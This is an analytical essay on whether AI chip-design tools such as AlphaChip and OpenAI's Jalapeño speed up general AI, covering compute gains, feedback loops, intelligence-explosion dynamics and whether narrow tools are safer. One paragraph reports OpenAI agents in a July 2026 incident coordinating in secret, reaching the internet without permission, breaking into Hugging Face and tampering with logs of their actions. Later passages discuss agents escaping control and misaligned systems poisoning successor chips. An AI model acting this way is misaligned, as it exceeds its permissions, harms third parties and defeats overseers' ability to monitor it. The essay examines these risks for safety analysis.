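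OpenAI may therefore have been catching up in 2026. A LessWrong user argues this in *gw's Shortform* (2026), saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After Spud, the company could quickly use the compute it had accumulated. Anthropic's record somewhat supports this explanation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. If OpenAI was catching up, the rate since February is a poor guide to the rate in 2027.

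Pachocki is more optimistic about the pace and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Both views could be right, since a company can catch up one year and make new discoveries the next.

The chart may also have measurement problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase says the chart may not correct for this. The blog also notes that the sample of code is small, but describes measurement problems as unlikely to explain the change in slope.

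We can't calculate a new value of r from the record, because converting loss into effective compute requires knowing the loss floor. If α is 0.093 and the floor on OpenAI's code is zero, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, but if the floor is 0.5, it is equivalent to about 130 times as much. OpenAI also didn't report how much compute it used for each model, a figure Raschka says he would love to see. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from chips.

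Capability has not shown a matching break. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index, which both summarise performance across tests, bends upwards in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also vary in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so test scores can rise while loss hardly changes, or loss can fall while scores hardly change. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the large gains that OpenAI's reasoning models brought when the company's pretraining loss was nearly flat.

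That also makes it hard to say how much future capability depends on better pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human. If so, compute for reinforcement learning could matter more than compute for the next pretraining run.

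### What faster progress does to a chip gain

When algorithms improve faster, a chip gain of a given size saves less time. If α is 0.093 and the floor is zero, 10% more compute lowers a loss of 0.8 by about 0.007. OpenAI would have needed almost four months to make that much progress at its rate before 2026, but would need about 17 days at its rate since February. A higher floor would shorten both periods in the same proportion.

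Adding 10% more compute gives 10% more effective compute whichever algorithms are used, so the gain in capability does not shrink in this way. Each extra chip also does more as algorithms improve. If algorithms become ten times as efficient in a year, a tenth of the chips can do what took the whole fleet a year earlier.

Some new algorithms make extra compute even more valuable. Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs did, so 10% more compute lowers a transformer's loss by a larger percentage. A future architecture that improves faster still would make every chip more valuable again, but an algorithm that reduces the compute needed by the same percentage at every scale would not.

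The calendar value could also recover if developers run short of compute for experiments. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson estimates that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a compute shortage holding it back, but he thinks one is still plausible later. If AI systems proposed ideas faster than a developer's chips could test them, 10% more compute would speed up the search for better algorithms as well as the training of the next model. The formula treats r as fixed, so it would underestimate the gain.

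## Who can spend the gain, and does their lead grow?

A better chip design can give every AI developer more compute, or give one developer a lead over its rivals. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute. If both get chips that do 10% more work, both have 110 units and neither moves ahead. If only one gets the chips, it has 10% more compute than the other. In both cases, the best general models improve by about two weeks of progress at recent rates. Who ends up ahead depends on what kind of company owns the improvement.

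### Companies that design chips and train models

Google designs TPUs and trains Gemini, so it can use a better chip for its own models without needing a customer or a chip seller to cooperate. It also supplies TPUs to other companies. In November 2026, customers had already claimed every TPU Google had, so they get part of any gain.

OpenAI joined this group with Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that AI companies design their own chips to secure more capacity, lower their costs and depend less on Nvidia. Jon Peddie Research describes OpenAI as short of power rather than money or floor space. If so, a chip that does more work per watt gives OpenAI more computing almost directly, even though the industry as a whole was mainly short of manufactured parts in late 2026.

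How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast other chips improve. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did at least 1.5 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast energy efficiency improves range from 29% to 40% a year. At those rates, the rest of the industry needs about 14 to 19 months to improve by a factor of 1.5. Most of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips will probably arrive towards the end of 2027, around 16 months after the tests. By then, their advantage over a rival's newest chips may be much smaller than the measured advantage over Blackwell. OpenAI would need to keep improving its design to stay ahead, and it plans several generations.

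Jalapeño's success is also evidence that experience in chip design does little to protect a lead. Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips are usually uncompetitive, but that on several openly available models Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. OpenAI started hiring its chip team in mid-2024, when Google had been using AlphaChip on TPUs since 2020.

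Knowledge also moves between companies. Richard Ho went from AlphaChip to OpenAI's hardware programme, and AlphaChip's two lead inventors have left Google to start a company. Google and OpenAI also share a chip-design partner, Broadcom. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reports that Broadcom helped develop the TPU and in April extended its work with Google to 2031. Contracts presumably stop Broadcom's engineers from passing one customer's secrets to another, but the engineers still remember what they have learned.

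Finished designs are harder to copy. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a survey of the field on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes data and existing designs as the industry's main barriers, because most real designs never leave the companies that made them. For example, anyone can download AlphaChip, but only Google has years of TPU blocks to pre-train it on.

### A chip seller

Nvidia supplies many laboratories, so a better Nvidia chip is mostly a shared gain. Nvidia can keep part of that gain by raising the price. Suppose a new chip does 10% more work and costs 5% more. A buyer with a fixed budget then gets about 4.8% more compute (1.10/1.05). If the chip costs 10% more, the buyer gets no extra compute.

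When a developer is short of power or chips, a higher chip price doesn't prevent the improvement from reaching general models, as long as the developer can pay it. If Nvidia can deliver only 1,000 chips, the developer gets 10% more compute from the better ones whatever they cost, though a higher price leaves it with less money for its next order. Such shortages were common in 2026.

A shared gain can still create temporary leads, because Nvidia cannot supply everyone at once. A laboratory that gets a new generation of chips six months before its competitors has an advantage until theirs arrive. Export controls can keep laboratories in China at a disadvantage for much longer.

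Nvidia also trains models, including the openly available Nemotron 3 Ultra. It could in principle keep its best chips for itself and try to build a lead in general AI. But it would lose sales, and its largest customers would have even more reason to design their own chips.

### A toolmaker

Ricursive Intelligence began as the clearest example of a company that wanted to sell chip design rather than chips or chatbots. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, AlphaChip's inventors, launched it in December 2025 with $35 million. Its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirm that it raised another $300 million the following month at a $4 billion valuation. Nvidia's venture-capital arm was among the investors. VKTR reports that Ricursive wants AI to keep improving the chips it runs on.

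Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* describes a "designless" industry in which any company could get a custom chip through Ricursive. Sequoia is an investor and has reason to be enthusiastic, but the costs show why customers might be interested. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million, which is more than Ricursive's entire $335 million. Roughly 50% to 70% of that cost is human labour, so halving the labour would save about $150 million to $230 million per chip.

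If Ricursive sells the same service to everyone, no customer gains a lasting lead from it. The benefits would still be uneven, because a customer with a finished design also needs wafers, packaging and memory. Google and OpenAI can order those in huge quantities, while a small company with an excellent design may have to wait for them.

Ricursive Intelligence makes chip-design tools, but it has also released a general-purpose language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a model with 65 billion weights, trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens of text. A variant of it runs the company's chip-design platform. Ricursive says the whole project cost $32 million and that Ripple scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of programming agents, the best result for an American model with downloadable weights.

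Ricursive's resources for training general models are still small next to OpenAI's. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token, Ripple's pretraining took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Ricursive's chips ran at about 40% of their peak. At that rate, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done the same amount of computation in about two hours. Ricursive also trained on Nvidia hardware, so a chip that its tool improves would help its own models only after someone manufactured the chip and sold or rented it to Ricursive.

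| Owner of the better design | Who gets more compute | What ends the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google or OpenAI | The owner, and any customers who use its chips | Better chips from rivals, perhaps within one to two years |
| Nvidia | Every buyer it can supply | For early buyers, deliveries to everyone else |
| Ricursive | Customers who can also get the chip manufactured | Rivals buying the same service or an equally good one |

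### The chip-technology loop

So far the gain has been a one-off. It would compound if better chips led to better AI, which then designed still better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, call this the chip-technology feedback loop. They consider what happens once AI does all the intellectual work of improving AI. For chips, that includes the research at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced circuits.

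Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Input is cumulative because today's technology depends on all the work done so far. A year of work by 200 people counts as twice as much input as a year of work by 100.

If AI does the research and the amount of research grows in proportion to output, the time for each doubling changes as follows:

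next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

To double output again, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but twice as much output is now available to do that research. In the table, the first doubling takes 24 months and the number of chips stays constant.

| r | Time for three successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24, 48 and 96 months | Progress slows |
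| 1 | 24, 24 and 24 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 24, 17 and 12 months | Progress accelerates |
| 4 | 24, 14 and 8 months | Progress accelerates quickly |

The human population is a much slower example of growth with r above 1. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people also meant more ideas about how to produce food.

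Davidson and colleagues reach their estimate of r for chips in several steps.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Past growth in FLOP per dollar, compared with all spending on hardware research | About 5 |
| Count only human thinking, assumed to be 60% of research inputs | About 3 |
| Allow for better chips training more capable models as well as running more of them | About 6 |
| Allow for the easiest improvements having gone | About 4 |
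| Allow for experts' warnings about physical limits | Lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

They estimate very roughly a 65% chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They chose that number by judgment rather than by formula, and they call the whole piece a rough research note. The third step matters most because it doubles r. Without it, r would still be about 2 after the same later adjustment for lost easy improvements, which is enough for acceleration.

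The historical figure is better evidence about the loop as a whole than about chip-design software. FLOP per dollar rose because of both new manufacturing processes and better designs, and the estimate does not separate their contributions. An AI that designs excellent chips but contributes nothing to TSMC's or ASML's research could have a much lower r.

### What a narrow tool changes

A narrow tool automates only a small part of that research. If layout were 10% of the intellectual work and a tool did it instantly, the remaining 90% would still take as long as before. Research would become about 11% faster and then stay at that speed.

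A better general model does not by itself improve a layout tool. Google may use AlphaChip to improve a TPU and then train a better Gemini on it, but that doesn't make AlphaChip better at placing macros. Google gets the benefit of one better chip each time it uses AlphaChip. For the gains to build on each other, they must also improve the tool, which could happen in three ways.

A 10% larger fleet is unlikely to make AlphaChip's layouts noticeably better. AlphaChip learns from practice, so extra computing might help it, but when the San Diego group gave it more training, it still mostly lost to annealing on wire length. Google can already easily supply even the 21,500 processor-hours AlphaChip needed for one circuit, which is about 900 processors working for a day. AlphaChip can also learn from each new generation of TPU blocks, but those arrive only every year or two.

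**General models had begun to improve chip-design tools by 2026.** According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI is working with Synopsys, one of the largest sellers of chip-design software, on models specialised for chips, and developers are connecting coding agents to existing design programs. The engine of Ricursive's platform is a variant of a general language model, so methods that make Ripple better at programming can also make the platform better at designing chips.

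**General models have replaced the tool** in parts of the work that involve writing and checking code. OpenAI says of Jalapeño that the models it offers to users "are helping improve the infrastructure used to run future models." Two startups have gone further with smaller chips. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Redwood outperformed Nvidia's Jetson, a computer for robots and similar devices. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reported on Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new architecture designed by AI agents. In tests, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that executes its instructions in order, or 3.83 times as much on the 15 tasks the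 agents had not tuned it for.

Neither startup has shown that the loop can produce better data-centre chips. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and the Frostbite results come from before manufacture. A simple in-order processor is also easy to design. Still, both examples show that AI can now do design work far beyond what a layout tool can do.

By the end of 2026, general models had partly closed the loop in which AI helps design chips that then make better AI possible, while a narrow layout tool on its own had not. Even general models had barely completed one cycle. OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño but was only due to start deploying the chip by the end of the year, so any better models it makes possible are still to come. Google may have completed a cycle with the TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified, but it has never said how large the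 gain was.

### Diminishing returns

Davidson and colleagues' method already accounts for the objection that chip improvements would get harder to find for AI researchers too, which would slow the loop. An r of 4 means that progress accelerates even though each doubling needs more research than the last, because AI supplies that research faster than the difficulty rises. The estimate holds only until r falls below 1, which must eventually happen as chips approach physical limits.

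Energy efficiency gives a rough idea of how much chips can still improve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that chips of the present kind could still become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a figure of 200. At today's improvement rate of 29% to 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take 16 to 21 years. If the first doubling took 24 months and r stayed at 4, AI would achieve the same gain in just under five years.

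Beyond that, engineers would need a different kind of chip. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought assumes ten erasures per FLOP, because an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least eight bits. This puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. But nobody knows how to manufacture chips close to Landauer's limit, so the two orders of magnitude are a better guide to what chip designers could achieve soon.

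### Physical experiments

New manufacturing processes require tests on real wafers. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by reducing r from 5 to 3, but that treats thinking as a partial substitute for experiments, so researchers can still make progress without more tests if they think enough. If every new idea needs a test, the dilution formula fits better. For example, if physical work takes 40% of the time needed to develop a process, unlimited AI researchers could make development at most 2.5 times as fast.

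This objection is strong for the part of the loop that runs through TSMC and ASML, but weaker for architecture and circuit design, where engineers can test most ideas in simulation and verify them before manufacture. AI could therefore exhaust the good designs for an existing process quite quickly and then have to wait for the next one.

### Manufacturing delays

Each cycle of the loop also includes making the chip. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of one cycle the generation time and argues that researchers have neglected it. A classic model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why it matters. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double computer speeds and then work twice as fast. The next doublings take one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

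That cannot happen if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, however much it achieves. The paper estimates that a round takes anywhere from seconds, for improvements to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced way of printing circuits. If each round also improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes steadily exponential once rounds reach their minimum time.

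OpenAI's Jalapeño chip gives a rough idea of the minimum time needed for a new chip on an existing process. OpenAI took about 16 months from its first hiring to tape-out, and planned to start deployment about 13 months later. If AI had designed the chip overnight, OpenAI would still have waited those 13 months. In the earlier example with r at 4, the third doubling takes 8 months, so manufacturing would already be delaying it.

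Delays limit acceleration more than they limit the size of the eventual gain. AI could use the wait to find a larger improvement for the next chip, and growth might then accelerate even if the rounds didn't get shorter. According to the paper, steady growth can also be dangerous if it is fast enough, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human research into each year.

### Software that outruns hardware

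Better algorithms don't require manufacturing new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the possibility that software improvements make AI dramatically more capable on the chips it already has. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would become about three times as efficient in the 13 months between a chip's tape-out and its first deployment, which makes a 10% improvement from a design tool look small.

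The software loop is faster but less certain to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for its r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and give it about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself. They think software has room to improve by around 12 orders of magnitude, twice as many as chips have.

If software alone falls just short of accelerating, adding chip research could still be enough, because Davidson and colleagues add the r values of the loops together. Software with an r of 0.8 and chip research with an r of 0.5 would each slow down alone, but together they reach 1.3 and accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from both loops at about 75%. That is lower than the 82.5% chance that at least one loop would be enough by itself if the two were independent, because they expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For instance, both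 will disappoint if extra intelligence turns out not to help research much.

Adding the values makes most sense over several years. If software progress accelerates sharply over a few months, a chip still in the factory can't contribute to it, and the developer that already has the most chips has the advantage. A better chip matters more if the software loop slows enough for the hardware to arrive.

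### Would the lead grow?

A loop that compounds does not necessarily widen a lead. Suppose a company's design tools make each generation of its chips an extra 10% better, and rivals have no such tools. After five generations, its chips are 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times as good as they would have been without the tools. If rivals instead copy each improvement one generation later, the company's advantage stays at 10%, although everyone's chips keep getting better.

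Google and OpenAI are best placed to keep a compounding gain to themselves, because each can use its own models to design its own chips, then train its next models on the compute those chips provide or free up. Nvidia and Ricursive also have models, but their businesses depend on selling the results to others, so their gains would mostly speed up the whole industry.

A lead that stays the same in months can still become more important. If a developer is three months ahead and progress speeds up tenfold, its models will be two and a half years ahead at the old pace. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that such a gap makes it more likely that one developer wins outright. The original lead could have come from chips, algorithms or an earlier start.

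## What does keeping a chip-design tool narrow still protect against?

If a narrow design tool can make general AI more capable, it is tempting to conclude that keeping the tool narrow makes nobody safer. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The tool increases usable compute.
2. The owner can move some of that compute to general models, directly or by displacement.
3. Somebody who controls the compute is willing and allowed to use it that way.
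4. More compute makes general models more capable.
5. So the tool makes general AI more capable.

Most of these premises concern engineering, and there is evidence for them, but the gains from current narrow tools are small. Under the earlier assumptions, AlphaChip's 0.9% power saving equals a day or two of progress.

The premise about willingness and permission is different because it depends on people. It would fail if every owner used the gain for something else, or if the law stopped them from training larger general models. There is plenty of willingness. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Permission varies more, since American export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers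 can buy. But when Google or OpenAI uses the tool, all the premises hold, and general AI becomes somewhat more capable.

### The missing premise

To conclude that keeping a chip-design tool narrow gives no protection, we must also assume that the total capability of the world's AI systems is the only danger that matters.

Suppose Google could get an identical TPU from either a placement program like AlphaChip or a general agent it has already trained. The agent can read the company's documents, write code and work for days without supervision. Either tool would lead to the same compute and the same future models. If total capability were all that mattered, Google would have no safety reason to prefer the placement program.

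An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 suggests a reason to keep a chip-design tool narrow. According to Chan and colleagues, the company had about 1,200 of its agents working on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents improvised a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. AlphaChip can't do any of this because it can only place macros on a grid.

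### A tool that acts against its users

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that an AI system needs three properties to escape human control: a range of actions it can take in the world, goals that lead it to favour some outcomes over others, and intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The paper argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control.

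AlphaChip has a goal only in a limited sense. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and AlphaChip's training similarly rewards short wires over long ones. But its actions are limited to the grid and its knowledge to circuits.

Bengio and colleagues also say that narrow systems in general are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape, even though they can outperform experts at predicting protein structures, playing chess or detecting cancer in scans. Developers train leading models on a wide variety of material because learning about one subject improves performance on others. That breadth can also give a model the knowledge to carry out a dangerous plan, and sometimes skills that nobody trained it for.

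They therefore suggest a way to make systems narrow on purpose. A safe general model would write training data about one subject, leaving out areas such as persuasion and hacking, and developers would train a separate system on that data. They think this could give "strong assurances" that the new system could not escape by itself, even if it were superhuman at its task.

They make two exceptions, both for narrow systems that are agents trying to preserve themselves. Several such agents might collude, each supplying a skill that the others lack. Or one might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. AlphaChip differs from this second case because it does not pursue a better AlphaChip. When its chips help to produce a better Gemini, people at Google make all the decisions in between. The argument about compute holds even if no AI system has the goal of improving itself, so a tool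 can be quite safe to use and still speed up general AI.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, takes a similar view of narrow systems in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He classifies AI by how autonomous, general and capable it is, and doesn't want anyone to build systems that are all three. He counts systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable" among the least problematic, with AlphaGo as his example. AlphaChip fits that description almost as well. Aguirre doesn't call such tools safe, though, and compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, rather than to a pet tiger.

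A placement tool can do damage by producing a slow or faulty circuit. But the losses fall mainly on the company designing the chip, and its engineers check the layout with other software before they send it to the factory.

This protection depends on what the tool can do, so general systems such as AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's design agents don't offer it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives reasons to think that a well-defined task may be enough protection. He points out that a translation system might benefit from knowing psychology, history and engineering, but it still only translates text. Developers who select systems for quality and efficiency will tend to eliminate those that use computation for other work.

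Drexler applies the same idea to engineering design. One component would discuss the client's wishes, another would turn them into a technical specification, and others would generate designs, simulate them and score the results. None would be tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world, and people would choose what to build. In his view, even superhuman design services organised like this need not bring the dangers of a general agent.

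His argument is convincing where off-task behaviour only wastes effort. It is much weaker where a system can do its task better by going outside it, because selection for performance then favours the behaviour he expects it to remove. OpenAI's agents also had a well-defined assignment, but they went outside it.

A misaligned general agent that writes circuit code might also hide something in the circuits on which later models will run. Chan and colleagues warn more generally that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors. The chip-design case is speculative, and verification would catch many attempts, but a program that only positions finished components has very little opportunity to try. A company that wants this protection needs a tool without the wider abilities, and won't get it by telling a general agent to work only on chips.

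### General AI that becomes more capable

Keeping a chip-design tool narrow offers much less protection against the models that other people train on the finished chips. If two tools improve a TPU by the same amount, they add the same amount of compute, whatever else they can do.

Bengio and colleagues expect the risk from AI agents to grow with that compute. An agent that is better at hacking or deception is more likely to escape human control, and one that can design bioweapons or control robots could do more harm after escaping. Their reassurance about narrow systems therefore doesn't cover the general agents that a narrow system's chips make possible.

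Drexler explained in 2019 how a collection of limited tools could drive rapid progress in AI, at a time when many researchers expected such progress to come from a single general agent that kept rewriting itself. He argued that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, none of which requires competence at everything. These include chip design, developing training algorithms and searching for better model architectures. As AI takes over more of these jobs, each advance speeds up the next. He saw "no obvious limits" to the resulting pace, although he thought people could readily control it. In his view, the process might produce a self-transforming agent but doesn't need one.

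Drexler, though sometimes reassuring about AI services, also devotes a chapter to their dangers. Someone could use them to build the kind of general agent that the services themselves are not, and criminals could use them to do harm. Keeping each tool narrow does not protect against an owner who uses the tools to build something broader.

The automation he predicted has largely arrived in software. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. But general models did that work, rather than the many specialised services he had in mind. Chip placement is closer to what he predicted, since specialised programs still do it very well.

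Narrowness can reduce the gain, because a company without general models would probably improve its chips more slowly. This gives some protection, but only because the tools are less useful, so a better narrow tool would remove it. For example, a program might only be able to turn a list of calculations into a plan for a chip. If its plans doubled the output of a developer's whole fleet, the gain would be worth more than three and a half months of progress at recent rates.

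Aguirre addresses this danger by pairing his approval of tools with caps on compute, rather than by relying on narrowness. The caps would bar owners from using the gain to train ever more powerful general models. If the caps held, he expects companies would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised. Without caps, a chip-design tool that he considers relatively harmless could contribute to the systems he most wants to prevent. Even with caps, he is cautious about whether people could manage powerful tools. His answer is "a clear...maybe", and he is hopeful only while the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems when he wrote.

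### Less time to prepare

Extra compute can also do harm by making capabilities arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that people would have less time to decide whether to develop a dangerous capability and to build defences against it. In cybersecurity the defenders might keep up, because they can use AI too. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

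*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar problem for political decisions. If AI produced a century of technological progress in a few years, governments would face a rapid series of choices that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons or the moral status of digital beings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

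Keeping a chip-design tool narrow still provides some delay before it speeds up AI. A tool that only designs chips can speed up AI only through those chips, which take time to manufacture and install (about 13 months after tape-out, on OpenAI's plan for Jalapeño). A general model that is good at chip design can probably also write training code and run experiments, and a developer can use better software almost immediately.

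Chan and colleagues' calculations suggest how much those 13 months could matter. In their scenario, AI does all research on AI software, the first doubling in software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Efficiency would then double a little over four times between a chip's tape-out and its first use, making the software roughly 20 times as efficient. The calculation assumes that neither compute nor data runs short, and its estimate of how much progress extra research brings is very uncertain. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether such an intelligence explosion is possible.

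A simpler example shows how smaller gains affect a deadline. Suppose a dangerous capability is 30 months away, a safeguard against it will take 24 months to build, and effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| What speeds up AI progress | When the capability arrives | When the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 30 months | 6 months before |
| A single 10% gain in compute | 29.5 months | 5.5 months before |
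| An extra 10% every year | 28.8 months | 4.8 months before |
| General models that double the pace of all AI progress | 15 months | 9 months after |

The chip gains in the table use up part of the safety margin, while the general models eliminate it. A 10% gain is a high estimate for a layout tool. On these numbers, a society worried about time should be much more concerned about AI that can do AI research than about AI that can place macros.

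That ranking could change if a shortage of compute is holding back AI research. AI systems that propose improvements still have to test them, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much compute the tests need. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers would then be waiting for chips, and a narrow tool that supplied more of them could take much more time away from society than the table implies. The tool matters less if small experiments are enough.

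### Power stations and ordinary design software

The argument about compute may seem too broad, because an objection to AlphaChip on these grounds would apparently apply to much of the electricity industry too. A new power station can give a data centre more usable compute, which the owner can use to make general models more capable. The placement software that Cadence sells can have the same effect. Chan and colleagues remark that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, so the feedback is not new either.

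Power stations contribute to general AI, but not every contribution is equally worrying. How much a contribution matters depends on its size, how fast the owner can repeat it, and whether one organisation can keep it to itself.

The gain from AlphaChip is not unusually large. In a data centre limited to one gigawatt, chips that use 0.9% less power would help about as much as nine extra megawatts of electricity. But a chip design is easier to replicate than a power station, because Google can use the same layout on every chip. In a 10-gigawatt fleet made up entirely of those chips, the gain would equal about 90 megawatts.

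AI tools differ more in speed. A design tool can start on the next chip within hours, even if the factory then takes a year, while a company that wants a second power station has to repeat most of the work. General models also get better at design as AI advances, while AlphaChip hardly improves and turbines don't. Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion may differ from earlier feedback loops in how much of the work AI would do.

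Some inputs to computing are also more exclusive than others. Any company can buy electricity or license Cadence's software, but only Google has a version of AlphaChip trained on years of TPU blocks.

| Source of extra compute | Size of the gain | Can the owner repeat it quickly? | Can one company keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Potentially large, at one site | No | Only the power it has contracted for |
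| Commercial placement software | Small | Yes | No |
| AlphaChip | Small | Yes | Mostly |
| General models that design chips | Uncertain, possibly large | Yes, and the models keep improving | Yes, if it keeps its best models private |
| A future narrow tool that doubles a chip's output | Large | Perhaps once per generation | Depends on who owns it |

AlphaChip differs from ordinary placement software mainly in being exclusive, and that may give little advantage, since Cadence's tool produced shorter wires in most of the San Diego tests. The reply explains why somebody can worry about AI chip design without worrying about every power station, but by the same standards, today's narrow tools deserve about as much concern as any other good design software. A narrow tool that doubled a chip's output and belonged to one company would deserve far more concern.

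### Compute that would have arrived anyway

World computing capacity is growing by 10% in a little over five weeks. If Google had never built AlphaChip, its engineers would have placed the macros themselves or bought software to do it, so the tool may only have changed when Google got its compute.

This objection reduces the effect we should attribute to the tool, because the tool should be compared with the next best method. If a commercial program would have made Trillium's wires 5% shorter than the human experts did, AlphaChip accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of its 6.2% improvement.

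But the growth that would have happened anyway consists of improvements like this one. Chips keep getting more powerful because many people improve many parts of them, partly with better design tools. Any one of those improvements looks dispensable, since at recent rates a 10% gain in compute equals only about 15 days of growth. Yet 24 such gains multiply to a nearly tenfold increase, which is about a year of growth.

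*AI tools for existential security* argues that society need not wait for helpful AI applications to emerge, because people have some control over when particular ones arrive. A company could use that control to delay a chip-design tool, or to give the first of the new compute to safety research. A two-week delay could matter a good deal if a safeguard is nearly ready, but hardly at all if nobody is building one.

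Early compute can do some good, because it can speed up safety research along with everything else. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that faster AI progress will favour the work that creates risks over the work that reduces them. Some of the work that reduces risks requires people inside companies to think through a decision, or the public to understand what has changed, and more chips do little to speed up either process.

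Another problem with the objection is that it matters who gets the compute first. Suppose a design improvement would have reached every developer in 2028, but a tool gives it to one of them in 2027. By the end of 2028 the world would have about as much compute as it would have had anyway, but one developer would have had an advantage for a year. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack it first. Keeping the tool narrow doesn't protect against this, because a lead in compute gives the same advantage whichever kind of tool produced it.

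AI progress that depends on better chips spreads power somewhat more widely. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, whereas one that also depended on designing and producing better chips would involve many countries and industries. Even a company with the best chip-design tool would probably have to order its chips from TSMC, which also supplies its rivals.

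## Where could the path from chip design to general AI be limited?

Limits could apply to the design tool, chip research, the chips, how owners allocate compute, training runs, or the capability of finished models. A limit on the design tool blocks only one source of extra compute. Limits on training runs or model capability apply however the developer got the compute, but they are harder to agree on and check.

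### Export controls on design software

The United States has restricted exports of chip-design software, though not because of AI tools such as AlphaChip. In August 2022 it began requiring licences for software used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type in the newest manufacturing processes. In May 2025 it told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three leading sellers, that they needed licences to supply design software to China. It withdrew that requirement about six weeks later, in early July, as part of a wider trade truce. The withdrawal did not cover the 2022 rule.

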